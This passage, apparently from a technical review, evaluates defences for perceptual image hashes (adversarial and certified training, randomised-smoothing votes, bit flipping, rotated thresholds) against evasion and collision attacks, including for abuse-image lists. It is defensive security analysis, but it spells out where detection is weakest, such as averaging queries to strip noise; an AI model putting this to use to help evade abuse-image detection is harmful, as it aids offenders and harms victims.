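Adversarial training greatly improved resistance with a small loss of accuracy when the network kept its real-valued output. The loss was larger for binary codes and grew with the perturbation budget used in training. Protection also weakened against attacks that exceeded that budget. In an easier search among about 500 other images, the network trained at 8/255 found 60.0% of originals under attacks at 16/255 and 15.4% at 32/255.

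These figures measure evasion only. The search always returns the nearest entry, and every query had an original in the database, so the test doesn't show how often a fixed match rule would flag an unrelated picture.

Li and colleagues also tested forced collisions with no limit on the perturbation. Starting from a plain grey image, they produced exact matches for their binary hash in every case they tried. The images made using an ordinary network were obscure patterns, while those made using the adversarially trained one showed the rough shapes of objects in the target picture. If this held generally, an attacker could still force a collision, but would find it harder to do so with a picture that looked nothing like the target. The published evidence is a pair of examples, and an attacker who started from a real photograph might do better.

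### DINOHash

Singhi and colleagues built DINOHash to identify AI-generated images by comparing them with a registry of known ones. It uses features from DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on unlabeled images and that describes each picture with 768 numbers. DINOHash reduces these to 96 uncorrelated numbers by principal component analysis and records the sign of each, giving a 96-bit code like NeuralHash's. *DINOHash*, a 2025 workshop abstract, describes an open release of the model.

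During adversarial training, an attack limited to 8/255 altered each picture, and a penalty measured the difference between the resulting 96 values and those of the frozen network. The researchers added a second penalty, with a weight of 500, for differences between the codes of unaltered pictures and the original codes, and found that it made training converge faster. They believed they were the first to train a perceptual hash adversarially, but Li and colleagues had done so three years earlier.

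Singhi and colleagues report that DINOHash improved the average share of bits preserved under ordinary edits by 12% over earlier hashes and watermarks. The tests were demanding, with a 20% crop from every side followed by strong JPEG compression and a further edit. But the researchers calculated the rate of false matches instead of measuring it, using a formula that assumes all 96 bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Uncorrelated features don't guarantee independent bits, and estimates that assumed independence had badly understated NeuralHash's collisions on faces.

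The results under attack are hard to interpret, partly because the paper does not define its "performance" measure. It reports 62.0% for DINOHash at 4/255 and 64.8% at 8/255, compared with 0.1% and 0.0% for NeuralHash. These figures could be the share of bits that stayed the same or the share of pictures that still matched. If they refer to bits, the attack at 4/255 flipped about 36 of DINOHash's 96, more than any usable match rule could tolerate. DINOHash's score also rose with the attack budget, which is odd because an attacker allowed 8/255 can make every change available to one allowed 4/255. The attack probably missed some of the most damaging changes, so the true scores may be lower.

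*Double Down on Defense* tested DINOHash on 300 pictures. White-box attacks evaded it for every picture, even at the smallest budget, by changing more than 20% of the hash bits. That budget allowed a typical change of 11.5 levels, while DINOHash's training used changes of at most eight. Black-box attacks with up to 1,500 queries succeeded for 3.7% of pictures at the same budget and 34.3% at the largest.

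Singhi and colleagues argue that hashes are naturally harder to attack than classifiers, because an attacker has to change about half of a hash's bits but only one of a classifier's outputs. This would be true only if a match held until half the bits had changed. With the eight-bit threshold they suggest for their own registry, flipping nine bits would be enough to avoid a match.

### Calculating the worst case

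Adversarial training protects a network against the changes found during training, but a better search may find more damaging ones within the same budget. Certified training replaces the search with a calculation that covers every possible change within the budget. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) applied certified training to perceptual hashing.

The calculation, called bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel could take and works out the resulting range after each layer. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a network of three layers that multiply by 2, 3 and 4. Between layers, a function called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the input can be anything from −1 to 2.

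| Step | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −1 | 2 |
| Multiply by 2 | −2 | 4 |
| ReLU | 0 | 4 |
| Multiply by 3 | 0 | 12 |
| ReLU | 0 | 12 |
| Multiply by 4 | 0 | 48 |

The output must therefore lie between 0 and 48 for any input in its range. For a hash, the program bounds every output number this way, then calculates the largest possible distance between the altered picture's code and the original's. If that distance is within the match threshold, no change within the budget can evade the match.

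In this example the bounds are exact, but in larger networks they are usually too wide. Suppose two values in a layer both equal the input *x*, which again lies between −1 and 2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent and gives a range from −3 to 3. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the bounds are useless. Linear bound propagation takes more computation but tracks how each value depends on the input, so it can cancel the two. Yang and colleagues use both methods.

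Certification can fail even when no attack exists, because the bounds may be too wide. Certified training therefore aims to make the network more stable and to make its stability easier to prove.

### The three penalties in CertPHash

CertPHash gets its missing labels from an existing hash. For photographs, Yang and colleagues trained a network to reproduce PhotoDNA's 144 numbers, and for handwritten digits they trained one to reproduce PDQ's codes. Their training combines three penalties:

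*L* = *L*(evasion) + *λL*(collision) + *μL*(functionality),

where *λ* and *μ* set the weights of the second and third.

The anti-evasion penalty is an upper bound on the distance between the altered picture's code and its target code, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. The program may rotate, crop, recolour or compress the picture before calculating the bound, so the network also learns to tolerate benign edits.

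The anti-collision penalty uses a lower bound. For two different pictures, the program calculates the smallest distance *d* that their codes could have if an attacker altered both within the budget. If *Δ* is the match threshold, the penalty is

max(0, *Δ* − *d*),

so it disappears once the two codes are certain to stay farther apart than the threshold.

The functionality penalty discourages wide bounds inside the network and keeps active and inactive neurons in balance, which helps training settle on a useful solution. Despite its name, it doesn't measure how well the hash finds copies. The program phases the penalty out while raising the budget from zero to its final value. Adding the penalty raised the network's recognition rate by 20% for cropped copies and by 50% for mirrored ones.

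Training on photographs took 5.9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.2 hours for ordinary training and 6.5 for adversarial training. Once trained, the network takes no longer to hash a picture.

### What Yang and colleagues certified against evasion

The table gives the share of 10,000 COCO photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, whose match was proven to survive any change within the budget.

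| Training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.40% | 57.28% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 99.96% | 97.44% | 40.66% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash, 1/255 | 100% | 100% | 93.93% | 79.51% |
| CertPHash, 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap between 100% and 0.01% at 8/255 partly reflects what could be proved. When Yang and colleagues attacked with slightly larger changes, they evaded the adversarially trained network for 68.8% of pictures and CertPHash for 1.01%. The adversarially trained network was clearly weaker, but it resisted the attack for the remaining 31% of pictures, even though almost none had a certificate.

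The certificate for 64 × 64 pictures can also cover larger uploads. If a service shrinks an upload by averaging neighbouring pixels, changes of up to eight levels per pixel in the original stay within eight levels in the smaller version. However, shrinking a picture this much also discards detail that might distinguish it from others.

The match rule is a more serious limitation. Yang and colleagues used the threshold of 1,800 that Prokos and colleagues had chosen for PhotoDNA, and some of the certificates might not hold under a stricter one. A hash that gave every picture the same code would also be certified against evasion for 100% of pictures, so the 100% figure means little without the false-match rate at the same threshold.

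### Collisions between handwritten digits

Yang and colleagues could certify resistance to collisions only for a four-layer network on MNIST's 28 × 28 handwritten digits. The calculation works backwards from a range of codes to the pictures that could produce them, and it required too much computation for the larger network they used on photographs. For pairs of different digits, they checked whether the sets of pictures that could match each digit overlapped. At a threshold of 90, which they took from earlier attack studies, they certified 95.41% of pairs as free of overlap, compared with 0% for networks given ordinary or adversarial training.

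This result is narrower than a guarantee against forced collisions. An overlap means that a single picture could match both digits, but an attacker doesn't need an overlap to force a collision. The attacker can alter one digit until it stops matching its original code and matches the other digit's code instead. Yang and colleagues attacked the certified digit network themselves and forced collisions for 21.36% of digits by changing pixels by up to about 13 levels. If both figures are correct, the certificate must leave such attacks open.

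For photographs, the only evidence that these hashes resist forced collisions is that attacks have failed. With changes of up to about 25 levels, Yang and colleagues forced collisions for 18.69% of COCO pictures on CertPHash and 21.73% on the adversarially trained network, so certification made little difference. Another test tried to make harmless celebrity portraits match the nearest of 6,000 pornographic pictures. None matched with changes of up to eight levels, 0.04% matched with up to 16, and 21.28% matched with up to 32.

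### Tolerance to ordinary edits

Yang and colleagues used ROC-AUC to compare how well the hashes tolerate benign edits. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen edited copy is closer to its original than a randomly chosen unrelated picture is, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Over 16 kinds of edit, CertPHash averaged 0.98, PhotoDNA 0.93, PDQ 0.92 and NeuralHash 0.84.

The network that scored 0.98 was trained with a budget of 1/255, while the 100% certificate required 8/255. The larger budget seems to have lowered scores only slightly. In the test with celebrity portraits and pornography, the two versions averaged 0.914 and 0.911, while NeuralHash averaged 0.802. CertPHash had the advantage of training on many of the edits used in the test, including mirroring, which NeuralHash does not tolerate.

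ROC-AUC is a poor guide to false matches on a large service. A hash could score 0.99 even if 1% of unrelated pictures were closer to the original than any true copy. With 300,000 listed images, a threshold that accepted all the copies would match each innocent upload to about 3,000 entries.

Training on more edits eventually made the hash worse. Yang and colleagues varied the maximum number of edits the program could apply to one picture. Raising the maximum from zero to two improved recognition of edited copies without adding false matches. At five, recognition fell and false matches rose from zero to between 4% and 10%, depending on the edit tested. The researchers suggest that the codes of different pictures had become too similar and that a stronger anti-collision penalty might help. They also think the network needed more training time, so the result may not be a fixed limit. Removing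 the penalty also raised false matches, while making it ten times stronger slightly reduced recognition of copies.

### The 2026 re-test

In August 2026, *Double Down on Defense* tested two CertPHash networks, C-PDNA (based on PhotoDNA) and C-PDQ (based on PDQ), as part of its evaluation of a defence called DualShield. Without DualShield, white-box attacks evaded C-PDNA in 94.2% of cases and C-PDQ in 94.7%. Black-box attacks, limited to 1,500 queries, never succeeded against either network.

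The white-box figures are averages over three budgets, which the study gives as ℓ2 norms of 40, 90 and 180. The pictures had 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, on a scale from 0 to 1. A norm of 40 therefore corresponds to a typical change per value of

40 / √786,432 = 0.045, or 11.5 levels.

The next table puts these attacks on the same scale as the earlier results for photographs.

| Test | Change per colour value, in levels | Evaded, PhotoDNA-based network |
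|---|---|---|
| Certificate of Yang and colleagues | At most 8 | None, proved for every test picture |
| Attack by Yang and colleagues | Typically 8.5 | 1.0% |
| Re-test, norm of 40 | Typically 11.5 | 82.7% |
| Re-test, norm of 90 | Typically 26 | 100% |
| Re-test, norm of 180 | Typically 52 | 100% |

At this picture size, a change of at most eight levels per pixel value has an ℓ2 norm of at most 27.8. The attacks in the re-test used nearly their full budgets on average, which put them outside the 8/255 certificate. They were also far outside Yang and colleagues' separate ℓ2 certificates, which cover norms of up to 0.2 on the smaller pictures.

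The re-test's calculations partly support the proofs, and the re-test does not refute them. It certified C-PDNA at an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 for 98.3% of 300 pictures, close to the 98.5% to 100% that Yang and colleagues reported for different versions. It did not recalculate the 8/255 certificate. C-PDQ did worse, with 90.7% of pictures certified at a norm of 0.1 and none at 0.2, but Yang and colleagues had certified their PDQ-based network only on handwritten digits.

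The results show how little protection may remain just outside the certified range. The evasion rate rises surprisingly steeply, from 1% to 83%, with three more levels of change. Part of the increase may come from a stronger attack, a different match rule or a different version of the network. Yang and colleagues themselves evaded the version trained at 1/255 for 55% of pictures, and the version used in the re-test is not reported.

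Evasion reduced image quality. The altered pictures for C-PDNA had a mean SSIM of 0.62 at a norm of 40 and 0.33 at 90. Someone sharing illegal images might accept visible noise as long as the picture remained recognisable. The re-test began at a budget so large that ordinary NeuralHash also failed every time, so it can't show how much more distortion is needed to evade CertPHash.

The false matches are a more serious problem for CertPHash than the evasions, because they occurred with unaltered pictures and so do not depend on the perturbation budget. C-PDNA matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs, and C-PDQ matched all of them. At C-PDNA's rate, an innocent upload would match about 17,700 entries on a list of 300,000.

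These rates depend on the match rule, which the study describes inconsistently. It states both that the unmodified hashes kept their own matching rules and that all eight used a limit of 20% differing bits. Yang and colleagues had compared codes like C-PDNA's by the total difference between their 144 numbers, so a change of rule could account for some of C-PDNA's false matches. Their results can't show whether it did, because they report false matches at the threshold that gave the best result, not the one used for their certificates.

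A further experiment suggests that C-PDQ's problem lies in the codes themselves. In *RD-PHash* (2026), Jiang, Sun and colleagues measured how evenly each bit was divided between 0 and 1 across 1,000 COCO photographs. They used entropy, which is 1 for an evenly split bit and 0 for one that never changes. Ordinary PDQ averaged 1.00, while two PDQ-based versions of CertPHash averaged 0.50 and 0.43, the lower figure being for the larger training budget. At 0.43, two unrelated pictures would differ in only about 16% to 22% of their bits on average, instead of 50%. A limit of 20% would then match a large share of unrelated pairs, and Yang and colleagues' limit of 90 out of 256 bits (about 35%) would match nearly all of them.

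Jiang and colleagues also found that black-box attacks flipped nearly as many bits in CertPHash as in ordinary PDQ. Their study and the re-test have three authors in common and propose competing defences, so neither is an independent check on the other. But low entropy would be expected if training had achieved stability by making the codes of different pictures more alike.

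## Defences added at the matching step

Replacing a perceptual hash means hashing every listed image again. A service that wants to avoid this can change how it compares images instead. DualShield, which *Double Down on Defense* introduced in August 2026, adds two protections to an existing hash. When someone uploads an image, the service compares it with the reference many times under random noise and takes a vote. The owner of a reference image also hardens it before publishing it, which means altering it slightly so that later copies are easier to recognise.

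### Voting over noisy copies

DualShield adds fresh random noise to both the reference and the upload for each comparison, then hashes both and applies the usual match rule. The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.10 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 256 levels. The majority result of 100 comparisons decides whether the images match. DualShield uses another 5,000 comparisons to measure the size of the majority, which determines how much change the service can certify.

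An evasion attack often changes a picture only just enough to stop its hash matching. Many noisy versions of the altered picture will match again, so the vote can still identify it.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far an attacker can shift an image before that vote can change. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it also applies to a hash comparison, which is a classifier with two answers, match and non-match.

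### Deriving the certificate

Suppose a share *p* of the noisy comparisons match. If an attacker changes the upload, every noisy copy of it shifts by the same amount. The service knows *p* but not the shape of the region where copies match, so the proof must cover the worst possible shape. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst shape has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change.

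With a flat boundary, only the noise in the direction of the change matters. It follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and a share *p* of the curve lies on the matching side. The boundary is therefore Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations from the upload, where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. The majority changes only when the centre of the cloud crosses the boundary, so the match survives every change with an ℓ2 norm below

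*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

If 90% of comparisons match, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.10 × 1.28 = 0.128.

The service can only estimate *p*, so it uses a cautious lower limit. Even if all 5,000 comparisons match, *p* may be slightly below 1. DualShield accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of error, and a true share of 99.862% would produce 5,000 matches in a row with that probability, so the lower limit is 0.99862. Φ⁻¹(0.99862) is 2.993, which gives a radius of 0.2993.

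At this noise level, 5,000 comparisons can certify a radius of at most about 0.3. *Double Down on Defense* reports a mean radius of 0.2993 for seven of its eight hashes and 0.2987 for NeuralHash, so nearly every pair of images reached the limit. The similar means therefore reflect the test's settings and don't show that the hashes are equally robust. C-PDQ, the network that matched every unrelated pair in the same study, also has a mean of 0.2993. Doubling the radius at the same noise level would take more than six billion comparisons.

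The certificate also assumes a vote with unlimited comparisons. Near the edge of the radius, the true majority may be barely above half, and a vote of 100 comparisons could easily give the wrong result. Cohen and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their classifier, which declines to answer when the vote is close. An attacker can force it to decline with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius.

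### How small a radius of 0.3 is

The certified radius and the attack budgets of 40, 90 and 180 are all ℓ2 norms for 512 × 512 colour images with pixel values from 0 to 1, so they are directly comparable. The smallest budget is about 134 times the certified radius, and the largest is about 600 times.

Changing every colour value by one level gives a norm of 3.5, nearly 12 times the radius. The certificate would cover a one-level change to fewer than 1% of the values. Saving a picture as a JPEG will usually change it more than that.

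The radius is also smaller than the changes made in some known attacks on unprotected hashes. When Struppek and colleagues altered pictures to flip at least one bit of NeuralHash, the changes had a mean norm of 0.36 on this colour scale. Their images were smaller than DualShield's, and the same typical change per colour value would have a norm of about 0.5 at DualShield's image size. Under the looser match rule used with DualShield, an attacker has to flip at least 20 bits, which takes an even larger change.

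More noise would increase the radius, but it would also hide what the picture shows. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, raising *σ* from 0.25 to 1.00 reduced accuracy on unattacked pictures from 67% to 44%. Certifying a norm of 40 with 5,000 comparisons would require a *σ* of about 13, or 13 times the full range from black to white. No hash could recognise a picture through that much noise, so the only evidence that DualShield resists the larger attacks comes from tests.

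### Hardening the reference image

Owners can harden an image before publishing it. A program makes 200 small adjustments to the image to help altered copies match it under noise while keeping unrelated images from matching, and changes no colour value by more than 16 levels. The owner publishes the hardened image and the service stores it as the reference, so an attacker who downloads it has a harder time altering it enough to avoid a match.

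The table gives the share of white-box attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three budgets, and the share of copies missed after mild ordinary edits.

| Hash | Evaded, no defence | Evaded, noise only | Evaded, noise and hardening | Edited copies missed, no defence | Edited copies missed, noise and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100% | 71.3% | 20.6% | 0% | 7.7% |
| DINOHash | 100% | 53.1% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
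| HybridHash | 100% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| SSCD | 100% | 79.9% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 23.6% |
| SimDINO | 100% | 83.6% | 43.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| ViT2Hash | 100% | 40.7% | 12.0% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| C-PDNA | 94.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| C-PDQ | 94.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 6.0% |

Including the two CertPHash networks, C-PDNA and C-PDQ, lowers the average attack success rates. Without them, 58.4% of attacks succeed against noise alone and 15.8% against noise with hardening.

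Under the attacks tested, the full defence worked well against changes that left the picture in reasonable condition. Attacks never evaded the fully protected NeuralHash at a norm of 40, and did so 1.7% of the time at 90. At 180, the largest budget, they succeeded 60.0% of the time, but the altered pictures were ruined, with a mean SSIM of only 0.20.

Black-box attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time without a defence, 18.0% with noise alone and 1.3% with both noise and hardening. Most of the improvement came from adding hardening.

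### The cost in missed copies and image quality

Adding DualShield to SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images, made ordinary cropping more effective than the white-box attack at evading detection. Cropping pictures to 90% of their width and height hid 79.3% of copies from the protected hash, compared with 2.0% without protection. Rotating them by two degrees hid 69.0%, and neither edit requires knowledge of the hash.

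The two parts of the defence, noise and hardening, had different effects on the miss rate for images with ordinary edits. For NeuralHash, noise alone raised the average miss rate from zero to 12.7%, and hardening brought it back down to 7.7%. For SSCD, noise raised it to 13.4% and hardening raised it further, to 23.6%. Hardening eliminated SSCD's misses after changes in brightness and contrast but added many after cropping, rotation and blurring. It may have tuned the reference too closely to the exact position of its pixels.

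The study describes the hardening changes as imperceptible but reports visible differences in texture for DINOHash and HybridHash. Mean SSIM between the original and hardened images was 0.99 for C-PDQ and 0.92 for C-PDNA, but about 0.74 for NeuralHash, 0.68 for SSCD and 0.63 for ViT2Hash. An attack on the unprotected ViT2Hash at a norm of 40 gave almost the same SSIM, 0.62. Hardening can change each value by up to 16 levels, which allows a norm of up to 56, so the defender may change the image more than the weakest attacker tested. An artist might not accept changes that large, but weaker hardening would give less protection.

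### An attacker who plans for the noise

The certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything about DualShield, as long as the attacker can't control the noise, but the measured success rates depend on how well the attack was adapted to the defence. The study's white-box attacker knows the defence, but the description of the attack doesn't mention averaging over the noise. The researchers apparently computed each altered picture without noise and then tested it under fresh noise.

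A better-adapted attack would try to change the result of the vote. DualShield's hardening program uses averages over 16 noisy copies to make a match more likely. Until someone tests an attack that uses such averages to prevent a match, 11.8% is best read as a lower estimate of what a fully informed attacker could achieve.

Noise is also a weak defence against black-box attackers who can repeat their queries. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that add noise to each input once, without taking a majority vote. Protection depended on the size of the defender's noise relative to the changes the attacker used to probe the classifier. When the two were equally small, one standard attack almost never failed. They also objected to majority votes because a vote gives the attacker steadier answers, which makes gradients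 easier to estimate.

Qin and colleagues argued that averaging repeated queries would help an attacker only a little against their defence, but Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that determined attackers can average the randomness away or make more queries. Both groups accept that noise slows an attack. This is useful on a server that limits queries, but much less so when attackers can run the hash themselves.

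### Why DualShield fits illegal images poorly

DualShield's hardening step suits a photographer or news agency that controls the first publication of an image. Organisations that list child sexual abuse material don't have that control, and offenders already have the unhardened originals. An organisation could harden its own stored copy, but the copies in circulation would remain unhardened. The study tested only attacks that started from the hardened version.

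The noise-only results are therefore the relevant ones for illegal images. In that setting, white-box attacks evaded NeuralHash 71.3% of the time, and 43.7% even at the smallest budget. The mean certified radius was 0.17, and only 51.3% of pairs had a certificate at 0.2. NeuralHash probably wasn't trained on such heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images to avoid this problem, but DualShield is meant to work without retraining.

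DualShield also adds noise to the reference image before hashing it, so a service cannot run it with only the ordinary hash list it receives. The organisation holding the images could instead supply hashes of many noisy copies. With 5,000 copies per image, a list of 300,000 NeuralHash entries would grow from 3.6 megabytes to 18 gigabytes.

The earlier *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) averages the feature vectors of noisy copies instead of voting on match decisions. It would need less storage, because a service could store one averaged vector for each listed image. The paper proves that the label of the nearest stored image would not change within a certified radius, which is different from a guarantee about a fixed match threshold. Its formula cannot give a radius above about 1.35*σ*, however many noisy copies the service uses, while DualShield reaches 3*σ* with 5,000 comparisons.

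Private matching on the user's device creates further obstacles. Apple's protocol tested whether two scrambled hashes were identical and hid the result from the device. A vote would require many tests for each photo and a way to count the matches without revealing them. Heavy noise would also change at least one bit of the hash in most tests, so exact matching would rarely find a majority. If the user's device generated the noise, someone who had modified the device could choose that noise, which would void the certificate.

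### Flipping hash bits at random

Madden and colleagues proposed adding randomness to the hash instead of the image. Their defence inverts a random share of the bits before returning a hash. These flips add noise to the responses a black-box attacker uses to estimate gradients. To estimate them, the attacker divides by the tiny size of each change to the image, which magnifies the noise. Madden and colleagues calculate that, with typical values, the noise would be at least 10,000 times as powerful as the signal.

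The defence was tested with the same black-box attacks and limits as the evasion tests. The table gives the best attack's success rate before and after the defence inverted 10% of the bits.

| Bits that must change | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% → 100% | 64% → 0% | 99% → 21% |
| 20% | 100% → 99% | 10% → 0% | 77% → 5% |
| 30% | 92% → 27% | 1% → 0% | 28% → 2% |

The defence did little for PhotoDNA unless attacks had to change at least 30% of the bits to evade detection. Inverting 20% or 30% of the bits gave almost the same results as inverting 10%, perhaps because 10% was already enough to disrupt these attacks.

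None of the attacks repeated queries to counter the defence. Suppose that each bit has an independent 10% chance of being wrong in every answer. An attacker who submits the same picture 11 times and takes the most common value of each bit would recover the whole 96-bit hash about 97% of the time. The attack would then need 11 times as many queries. An attacker with a copy of the function wouldn't need the extra queries, because they could compute the hash without the random flips.

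Madden and colleagues did not measure how many true copies the defence would miss. Inverting 10% of NeuralHash's bits, or about ten, would make even an unaltered copy fail an exact match. Allowing ten more differing bits would restore those matches but make false matches far more common. The service could avoid this problem by matching the true hashes internally and inverting bits only in the hashes it shows to outsiders. The defence would then protect only services that reveal hashes.

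### Spreading the margins in pHash and PDQ

RD-PHash, which Jiang and colleagues developed for pHash and PDQ, changes only the last step of the hash and requires no training. In both hashes, a few light and dark patterns in the picture are very strong, but most have strengths close to the median that separates 1s from 0s, so a small change to the picture can flip many bits.

RD-PHash multiplies the list of pattern strengths by a fixed random matrix before turning them into bits. The matrix acts as a rotation, mixing the strengths without changing the overall length of the list. Take two strengths, 10 and 0.2, and use zero as the threshold for simplicity. An attacker can flip the second bit with a change slightly larger than 0.2. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

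(10 + 0.2)/√2 = 7.2 and (10 − 0.2)/√2 = 6.9,

so flipping either bit now takes a change of about 7. The attacker gains nothing from the rotation itself, because it leaves the size of any change the same.

In practice the gain is smaller, because a random rotation of 256 values still leaves some near the threshold that decides each bit. If the rotated values follow a bell curve, about two of PDQ's 256 will be less than 1% of the typical distance from that threshold. RD-PHash therefore can't protect a system that requires identical hashes, but it can help one that also matches hashes differing by a few bits, because the attacker then has to flip many bits.

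Jiang and colleagues tested the defence on 400 photographs and AI-generated images. At the same ℓ2 budget, attacks flipped up to 71% fewer bits than in the comparison hashes. The white-box attacker knew the random matrix, so the improvement did not depend on keeping it secret. The white-box attack still flipped a significant share of the bits, and they tested only one white-box and one black-box attack.

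The defence had no obvious drawback in ordinary use. RD-PHash performed as well as the original hashes on compression and changes in brightness, and better on cropping and rotation. Its bits remained almost evenly split between 0 and 1, with an average entropy of 0.97 for pHash and 1.00 for PDQ. But evenly split bits can still be correlated, as they were in NeuralHash's codes for faces, and a sample of 1,000 images is too small to reveal the rare false matches that matter on a large service.

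Jiang and colleagues did not design RD-PHash for neural hashes. NeuralHash would probably gain little from it, because its hashing matrix already mixes all 128 features into each bit.
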